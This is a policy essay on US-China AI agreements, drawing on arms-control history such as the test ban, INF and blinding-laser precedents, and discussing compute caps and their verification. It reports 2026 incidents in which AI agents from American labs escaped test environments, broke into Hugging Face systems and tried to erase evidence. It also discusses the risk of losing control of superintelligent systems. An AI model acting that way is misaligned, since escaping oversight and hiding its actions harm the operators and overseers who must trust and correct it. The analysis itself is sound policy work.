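These incidents come closer to meeting the other requirements. They were public, and their cause was unusually clear because the developers said their own models were responsible. But the United States and China shared the threat only in part, since every agent in these accounts came from an American company. A Chinese official could reasonably see the incidents as an American problem that might spread.

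The comparison with earlier shocks is weakest on the remedy. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests, which naturally suggests fixing the tests and requiring that such accidents be reported. A cap on training follows only if one believes that more capable agents will escape from well-built tests too. OpenAI's reaction gives that belief some support, because the company paused training its most capable models in September instead of merely repairing the test environment.

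A larger disruption came in November, when computer failures halted air travel across the United States and hit banks, national security systems and hundreds of millions of Microsoft users. The failures affected more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Cybersecurity experts linked them to companies rushing to fix software flaws, which AI tools now find faster than before. The top US intelligence official described them as separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes. If the experts are right, AI contributed to the most disruptive technical failure of the year, but only indirectly. There was plenty of alarm but no agreed cause, as with the ozone hole before the flights from Chile.

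### Did the July attack produce the incident channel?

There are many signs of an AI channel before July, which is evidence against the claim that the Hugging Face attack caused the agreement of 25 September.

The idea goes back to a 2023 meeting between American and Chinese leaders at Woodside, California. Xi appeared to want an emergency line for AI, the Los Angeles Times reports, and the two governments authorised talks that began in Switzerland in 2024. The talks went badly, with the Chinese delegation treating runaway AI as an academic worry and turning the conversation to American export controls. When Trump took office, his team showed little interest in continuing, according to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan told the newspaper in May 2026 that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

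He was referring to Mythos. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over the model had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that month. On 10 May, more than two months before Hugging Face disclosed anything, a senior administration official told reporters, "We should establish a channel of communication on that matter." Some of the groundwork was already in place by late April, when a press profile cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

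The Beijing summit made these plans public. Reuters' David Lawder reported on 14 May that the two delegations were discussing guardrails. Five days later, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. The Daily Signal's *Hegseth* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, also said at the end of the month that the two countries had agreed to keep talking about guardrails. So the July attack did not prompt the plan for a channel or the two governments' decision to talk.

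The trouble that the laboratories' own agents caused over the summer may have changed the subject of the talks. In May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the talks for the United States, was concerned about theft and misuse. He wanted practices that would "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", he told CNBC in an interview quoted by Semafor. On 20 September he proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which would also cover accidents, LB.ua reports. But the May channel was also meant for emergencies, and aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, noted at the time that the Chinese announcement had left the scope of the dialogue open.

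The attack may also have made agreement by September more likely, but the evidence is thin. VOA connects the channel to Hugging Face and the Australian breach only through outside experts who spoke after the summit. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, thought an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the line. Bessent gave a more general explanation, telling CNBC on 21 September that the important thing was to start a dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制*, a Taiwanese report. The summit also set a deadline, since Xi was returning Trump's visit and officials on both sides would have wanted something to announce.

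The outcome was still open on 21 September, four days before the announcement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted, and Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* that Trump had not yet approved the idea. The summer's incidents could therefore have tipped the decision, but neither report shows that they did.

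Most likely, Mythos revived an old proposal in the spring and the summer's incidents helped it along. If so, the count starts no later than 10 May, and the agreement took at least 138 days. Counted from Woodside, it took nearly three years. The hotline has a similar history, except that its proposal made no progress until the 1962 crisis, while the AI channel was already progressing when the agents attacked.

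The 71 days are also only the time it took to reach an announcement, whereas the five months after Chernobyl produced two treaties. The White House fact sheet left unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November Bessent had still not said whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

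Crediting the November outages with starting the AI talks would be the same mistake. On 10 November, before the week of the outages, Bessent had already outlined talks on testing models before release and on preserving human control. Trump announced on 20 November, with the failures still in the news, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted the trouble the outages were causing him.

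### Too late, or the wrong lesson

People who expect little from a future shock have three worries. The first is that it will come too late. Diplomats in Vienna could spend the summer after the Chernobyl fire drafting the notification convention, but they might not have that chance after an AI system had permanently escaped human control. A warning helps only if governments have time to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force before the damage is irreversible. The notification convention took six months from the explosion to entry into force. The Montreal Protocol took more than three and a half years from the discovery of the ozone hole, and a limit on AI development would probably take closer to that long. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

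The incidents of 2026 weaken this worry a little, because they show that AI can fail in alarming ways before it fails disastrously. But the agents at Hugging Face tried to erase the evidence, and if more capable systems are better at this, governments could miss the next warning.

The second worry is that governments may blame each other for an AI incident. Wind patterns pointed to the Soviet Union within hours of the Swedish alarm in 1986, but an intrusion by a runaway agent can look exactly like espionage. OpenAI needed four days after the disclosure to identify the agents as its own, even though the intrusion was at an American company that had every reason to cooperate. Had the agents entered a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent those days wondering whether Washington had sent them. Bessent has already used AI-related attacks to argue for competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump,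 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Having a working incident channel before the next shock would reduce the risk of misplaced blame.

The third worry is that a shock speeds up the race, as Hiroshima and Sputnik did. Mythos partly had this effect. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair". Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was of the utmost importance, and he thought that lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Three days before Trump and Xi met in November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. But Mythos also brought the two governments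 back to talks, which neither Hiroshima nor Sputnik did for long. One reason may be that both countries depend on software full of the flaws that Mythos can find.

Accidents should be less likely than demonstrations to intensify a race. The July attack showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers, but also that OpenAI could not control them, and no army wants a weapon that might attack targets it didn't choose. How leaders interpret the next event will depend on whether they first notice the AI's skill or its developer's lack of control.

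### What the shocks so far can support

AI has had enough of a shock for a notification agreement. The incidents were public, the developers admitted the cause, and a duty to warn other countries is the obvious remedy. Governments saw the need for this without any deaths, but the present channel is vague, which suggests that a worse accident would have produced a firmer agreement.

AI has not yet had the kind of shock that would lead governments to limit its development. The harm so far has been small, and better-run tests look like an adequate remedy to anyone who doesn't already fear more capable systems. The incidents did help move the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic towards common limits. Governments would probably follow only if an event showed that the danger comes from capability itself and that careful developers can't contain it, much as the flights from Chile tied the ozone hole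 to chlorine. An event that clear could come too late. The Montreal precedent offers a way round this, since governments there adopted a modest first limit before they had the proof.

A human-control agreement may not need a shock. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and no accident prompted Biden and Xi's nuclear statement in 2024. In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached a further understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put it in a written statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He may be right about binding limits on weapons that armies already rely on, where that reliance is the main obstacle.

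## Is advanced AI too useful to armed forces to restrict?

Defence ministries have less reason to oppose a treaty on a weapon with little military value, and cheating is less worrying. A rival that secretly keeps such a weapon does little damage, so governments can sign without first agreeing on strict inspections. Generals object to giving up a valuable weapon, and every state wants proof that the others have given theirs up.

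Armed forces already use AI to find targets and guide drones, and the United States and China both plan to use much more of it. A weapon's value doesn't by itself rule out a serious treaty, though many sceptics think it does for AI. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy almost 2,700 missiles that both had built at great expense.

### A laser that armies could do without

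Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. By 1995 the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage enemy optics and eyes, and the Chinese state company Norinco was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. In September 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, and governments adopted the protocol the following month.

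The ban on blinding lasers is narrow. It covers the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not research or possession. Armies kept the lasers they cared about, which measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and accidentally blinding a soldier with one of these does not violate the ban. Armies gave up little by complying because they have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier, so they would also gain little by cheating.

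Campaigners like the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because governments acted before the weapon had spread. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, whereas autonomous weapons can react faster than people and keep working without a radio link. Few armies relied on blinding lasers, but many already had missile defences that could pick targets and fire at them on their own. The laser ban also concerned one cruel injury that drafters could easily describe, while autonomy is a matter of degree and an autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary bullet.

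Her argument is about a broad ban. It is weaker against a rule that covers only weapons armies themselves don't want, such as ones that nobody can switch off.

### Giving up germs

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, while the United States still had a working programme. His advisers had found the weapons slow and unpredictable, since a change in the wind could carry germs back to the troops who released them. The United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and it had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and did not provide for inspections.

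Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their own weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

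Nixon's officials thought biological weapons had little military value, but Soviet officials disagreed. A treaty that relies on a weapon's low value instead of inspections is safe only if the other side also thinks the value is low, or if cheating turns out to matter little. The Soviet biological weapons programme never decided a war or visibly changed the balance of the Cold War, but nobody can promise the same about a secret programme to build much more capable AI.

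### Why two rivals destroyed missiles they valued

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These were modern weapons. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach any capital in western Europe. The American Pershing II, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

That short flight time made the treaty attractive to Soviet leaders, who feared that Pershing missiles could destroy their command posts before they had time to respond, while their own SS-20s could not reach the American mainland. They gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did, but they removed a threat they had no good defence against. In return, the United States removed the SS-20 threat to its allies and ended a bitter dispute in Europe over the American missiles.

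Giving up the missiles left neither country defenceless. The missiles carried only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, and long-range missiles, submarines and bombers could reach most of the same targets. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the arms race. In February 1987 he dropped the demand that an agreement wait for limits on American missile defence, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

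A weapon's absolute military value, meaning what it can do, is different from the relative advantage it gives over a rival. The Pershing II and the SS-20 had high absolute value, but each alliance was arguably less safe with both in place than with neither. A state has reason to want a treaty when it would rather neither side had a weapon than both. It also has reason to cheat if being the only side with the weapon would be much better still.

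| Weapon | If both sides have it instead of neither | Gain from secretly keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Slightly worse for both | Small |
| Biological weapons | Worse for both | Small in hindsight, though Soviet leaders expected more |
| INF missiles | Worse for both, once the Pershing II had arrived | Limited, because other missiles could reach most of the targets and inspectors were watching |
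| Much more capable AI | Disputed | Possibly very large |

Relative advantage also depends on which countries are outside the treaty. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of building a banned missile, but American officials also complained that China was free to deploy hundreds of missiles in the banned range. Missiles of that range had become more valuable to the United States because China had them.

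### What armed forces do with AI

The best-documented military use of AI is sorting information. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines images with other data and suggests targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how an American army corps used the system and reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour.

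Armed forces have since used such tools in war. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, says that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These figures show how heavily the two armies rely on the software, but not whether it selected the right targets.

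In Ukraine the demand is for drones. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Hegseth, the US secretary of war, as calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". People still fly most of them, but AI can guide a drone through the last part of its flight after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of steering each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* (2026). Manufacturers there expect that reconnaissance drones will fly without an operator, but that people will still decide whether to strike.

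American plans go well beyond this. In a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first", with projects on drone swarms and AI agents for planning. He also wanted the military to have new commercial models within thirty days of their public release. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Its current rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but do not forbid autonomous weapons.

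China's leaders have stated similar aims. Their 2019 defence white paper predicted a shift towards "intelligent warfare", and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces. In 2025 Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its plans are much better documented than how its army would use AI in combat.

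These uses matter more for some of the three kinds of agreement than for others. A development limit would leave armies with the targeting software they have today. It would also have little effect on most drones, because the program that recognises a tank has to run on a small chip and needs far less computation to train than a leading general model. A broad human-control agreement would restrict things that armies are buying now. The figure of a thousand decisions an hour is a reason to doubt a strict rule that a person must properly examine each target, but it has little bearing on a cap on training compute.

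A limit on AI development would mostly deny armed forces capabilities that are still hypothetical. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, discussed the possibility of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not strike back. They were unsure whether AI could produce one. Even without proof, a government could refuse a limit because it thinks a rival might develop such a weapon first.

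If both countries had such a weapon, each would fear a surprise attack, much as Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II, so both would have a reason to prefer that neither had it. But the INF negotiators were dealing with missiles already deployed in West Germany and the western Soviet Union. Far more capable AI does not exist yet, so each government can still hope to be the only one that has it.

### The value of a weapon that nobody can control

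Some people think this hope is mistaken. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody can win a race to build AI far beyond human ability. If nobody knows how to control such a system, whoever builds it first will lose control of it. On this view, its military value is zero or negative, and a general who understood this would see no military loss in a ban.

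The argument holds if its premise is true, but governments have to act on a probability. Suppose a leader thinks that losing control would be ten times as bad as a decisive lead would be good. If nobody else is building the system, building it is worth the risk only when the chance of keeping control is above ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent. Few experts today would claim to be that confident.

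The calculation changes if the leader expects a rival to build the system anyway, with the same chance of losing control. Catastrophe is then equally likely whoever goes first, and the leader would rather win than lose if control holds, so racing looks better at almost any probability of catastrophe. This assumes that racing does not make an accident more likely, though it probably does, because each side has less time for safety work. The danger of losing control is therefore a strong argument for both sides to stop together, but a much weaker one for either to stop alone.

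States may also disagree about the probability itself. The difficulty of controlling pathogens helped persuade Nixon to give them up, but Soviet scientists spent nearly two decades trying to make them into better weapons. Today's disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Armies accept missiles that sometimes hit the wrong building, and an official may see an unreliable AI the same way, as a tool with an error rate that engineers will reduce. Tegmark worries about a system that works against its operators, and a low error rate on ordinary tasks would not protect against that.

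Hegseth's January strategy leans towards the official's view, since it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. A dispute with Anthropic the following month showed how strongly the Pentagon felt about its freedom of action. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

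This dispute was about present models, and an official could reject Amodei's terms while still fearing superintelligence. But the dispute gives some reason to doubt that armed forces will give up AI as soon as its makers warn that it is unreliable. They would need to believe the warning and think that their rivals believed it too.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the talks since then have been the most direct test of their willingness to restrict military AI. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

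The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that governments extend by adding a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement.

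The experts finished in early September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the UN documents, gives the fullest description of their text. The text calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to stop the weapon where feasible. RBC-Ukraine reports that before the experts agreed, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets which AI had selected in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had restated general principles of the law of war without agreeing on any new prohibition.

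On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the parties to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed an earlier resolution on these weapons, which the Assembly passed in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A large majority has therefore existed for years, but the United States has since joined the opposition.

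The parties then met for their five-yearly review conference, which ran from 16 November until about five in the morning on 21 November. Its main task was to decide what the experts should do next. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the result:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
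| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New binding protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference papers | New binding protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| **Adopted** | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The experts now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They do not have a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although they may recommend that the text become one. The mandate deliberately omits the word "negotiate". Some delegations had objected to it, the conference president told Swiss radio and television, according to Yeni Şafak. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, told Deen that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed at Russia's insistence.

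Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both have a point, because the experts will write an instrument for the first time, but the states that least want a binding one can still stop it.

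### Who objected, and why

Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the conference that existing law fully covers these weapons and needs no change. In Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's diplomatic academy, gave a more practical reason: Moscow worries that rules aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems it already has.

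The United States argued that autonomy can make war less harmful to civilians. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which American officials argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. They preferred non-binding rules because governments could update them quickly and apply them without waiting for ratification. In 2023 Washington was also worried about relative advantage. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it feared a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it.

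Israel also opposed binding limits, and Kommersant lists Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan among the sceptics. The position of France and Germany is less clear. The Guardian's account of the conference put them among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. But on 22 October they had joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog post that summarises an earlier Guardian report.

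Most of the objectors make or use advanced weapons, which fits the claim that military value was the obstacle. Their legal arguments may be sincere, but governments with few such weapons seldom make them. Ukraine doesn't fit this explanation as well. It is among the countries most dependent on drones, yet Antena 3 lists it, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine may have judged that it could keep the drones it needs under the proposed rules, or that limits on Russia would be worth accepting limits on its own forces.

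The conference was also a poor test because so much else went wrong. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, Rauf said, and the parties never adopted an agenda. With a war in Europe and a rule requiring consensus, they would have struggled to agree on a binding mandate even for a less useful weapon. Still, the United States had its own reasons for opposing a binding mandate, and it would probably have held out for a non-binding text even in a friendlier setting.

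If the experts did produce a binding protocol in late 2028, they would have drafted it in less than two years from their first session in March 2027. It would count as a fast treaty, though one that followed thirteen years of preparation. Governments that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions. RBC-Ukraine reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said a treaty can take as little as 15 months. A treaty negotiated this way would probably begin without the largest military powers, as the landmine ban did.

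### Which agreements armed forces could accept

A notification agreement requires little of armed forces if it leaves them some secrecy. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl did so by making reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI agreement could likewise make reports about classified military systems voluntary. This exemption would be a real loss, since a military cyber agent may be among the most dangerous systems that could escape, but the agreement would still cover the commercial laboratories where the known incidents of 2026 began.

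The prospects for human control depend on the weapon. Letting AI launch nuclear missiles would gain a state very little and could start a war that nobody chose, so states should give up little by jointly promising not to do it. Yet when the General Assembly's disarmament committee demanded human control over nuclear command systems in 2025, the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington and Moscow opposed it, although Biden had affirmed the same principle with Xi a year earlier. Nuclear powers may reject a restraint when others demand it, even if they would accept it in their own words.

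Neither Russia nor the United States is likely to accept a binding ban on most autonomous weapons in the next few years. A narrower ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict has better prospects, because commanders have little use for such weapons. The ICRC found broad support among the experts for such a ban, though their final text did not include it.

Military value is a less certain obstacle to a limit on developing more capable AI. Armies could keep the AI they now use, and would give up an advantage that may never exist or that nobody may be able to control. But each government would have to trust that its rivals had given it up too, and a government that cheated successfully might gain far more than the Soviet Union did from its biological weapons. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because Soviet and American leaders gave up valuable missiles once they thought they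 were safer without them. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet said it would be safer without more capable AI.

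## Can a ban be drawn narrowly and checked?

Before they stop building more capable AI, the US and Chinese governments would each want to know that the other had stopped too. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced the same problem with nuclear explosions and avoided it by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

Supporters of a cap on training compute hope for an equally simple line. The cap is easy to write down, but it is less clear whether inspectors could detect violations, or whether the cap would still matter after a few years of better algorithms.

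### Seven inspections or three

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders. An underground explosion mostly causes a tremor, and seismographs in the late 1950s could not always tell a small bomb from an earthquake. In 1958 an international group of experts studied the problem for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a complete ban. They also recommended an organisation that could send inspectors if needed (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). A team would visit the site if a seismograph reading looked suspicious, one American delegate explained in an oral history compiled by ADST (2016), an association that interviews former diplomats.

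Soviet leaders called this spying. According to the JFK Library, they also feared that inspections would reveal that they had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver.

The dispute turned into haggling over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, against an American proposal of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. After the missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three a year. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven.

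Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the lead American negotiator, had informally discussed the number of inspections with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that two to four inspections would be enough, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the talks.

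Three inspections might have been enough if the inspectors could go where they liked and do what they needed. James Goodby, an American official who worked on the test ban, told ADST that his side wanted to settle the terms of inspection before the number. He doubted that the Senate would accept only three, but thought that good terms might have brought the number down to five. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the terms. Khrushchev was more interested in "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that scientists from both countries had endorsed. Kennedy's science adviser warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for the boxes to replace inspections.

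In the summer of 1962, Goodby and a junior colleague, Thomas Pickering, had already drafted a partial ban, which left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. On 27 August the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice between this draft and a complete ban, but the Soviets rejected both. According to an IAEA history, in May 1963 34 American senators proposed a resolution supporting a partial ban. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept one.

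When the Western envoys reached Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He compared American promises not to spy with a cat's promise to eat the mice but leave the bacon. The envoys then turned to the limited draft. They gave up a clause that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, the Soviets accepted a clause that allowed withdrawal from the treaty, and most of the 1962 text survived.

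Narrow scope therefore explains why the Moscow talks were short, but not why they succeeded in 1963, because Soviet leaders could have signed nearly the same text almost eleven months earlier.

### What moved underground

The treaty achieved its main purpose. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, 528 of them in the atmosphere, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1963. France and China continued for another decade or more, but fallout still dropped sharply.

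Weapons development continued underground. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. In August 1963, the month of the signing, officials were already preparing a series of larger underground explosions. Three quarters of all Cold War tests took place underground, according to the United Nations.

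Kimball and Boese think the treaty also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see and feared most. Governments did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

The bargain was still a good one. Fallout was harmful in itself, and testing underground prevented most of it, though some explosions leaked. The negotiators had found a harm they could separate from the testing they still allowed.

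### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The Soviet fear of inspectors fits a general theory of why arms control fails. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why two rivals seldom agree not to arm against each other, even though they could often reach the same balance of power for less money that way.

Coe and Vaynman argue that each side will sign only if it can watch the other closely enough to catch cheating. But close inspection also reveals where the weapons are and how well they work, which would help an attacker. An agreement needs a level of inspection that reassures one government without endangering the other, and sometimes no such level exists. They found evidence of this trade-off in the Cold War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. If they are right, two governments can both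 want a limit and still be unable to agree on one.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The trade-off depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Anyone on the shore can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, so nobody has to go on board, but inspectors have to come closer when the two uses look alike. It also depends on how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the technology is widespread, close inspection will reveal a lot that has nothing to do with the treaty. Agreement is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike.

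Advanced AI has both problems. The same rack of chips can train a banned model, answer customers' questions or sort drone footage for an army. These uses look much the same from outside the building. An inspector close enough to tell them apart might also learn a company's training methods, discover a military customer or help somebody steal a model.

A compute cap applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to tell military work from civilian work. They do have to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model and measure the size of each training run. Engineers may be able to build a device that reports only those facts, though it is still mostly a research project. Inspections under the INF Treaty were similarly limited, letting inspectors check the missiles leaving a Soviet factory without touring the production line.

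### A training run under the draft treaty

The If Anyone Builds It draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's later paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same thresholds and describes in more detail how officials would apply them.

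Suppose a drug company wants to train a model with 10²³ operations, which falls between the draft's lower threshold of 10²² and its upper one of 10²⁴. This would take sixteen H100 chips at least ten weeks. The company's government first reports the run to the treaty's technical body, estimates its size, and gives the body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors visit the data centre, and both must approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only training methods from an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

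None of this applies to a training run below 10²² operations, which takes sixteen H100s about a week. The technical body can exempt a run above 10²⁴ operations, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto the exemption.

Scher and colleagues settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit at 10²⁴ because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods. By their count, 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. The draft's lower limit on further training is meant for these models, because anyone can already download many of them.

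MIRI's version on the book's website is less strict. If the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, though it can ask for more time. The agency also keeps what it learns about a lawful run confidential, whereas in the paper it shares this information with Washington and Beijing. Sharing it would give each government more reassurance but expose more of what its own companies are doing. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that this choice will be hard to negotiate.

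Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent for a numerical cap. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. But American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after the two sides had agreed to measurements at the test sites. A compute cap could run into the same trouble, because it is much easier to agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations than on who may count them.

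### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't count operations on chips they don't know about, so the draft would give governments 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared data centres and hand over a register of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

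Each kind of check would catch a different kind of cheating.

| Check | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going to a secret site | Misses chips sold before the treaty |
| Satellite images and electricity use | A large undeclared data centre | Does not show what a declared one is computing |
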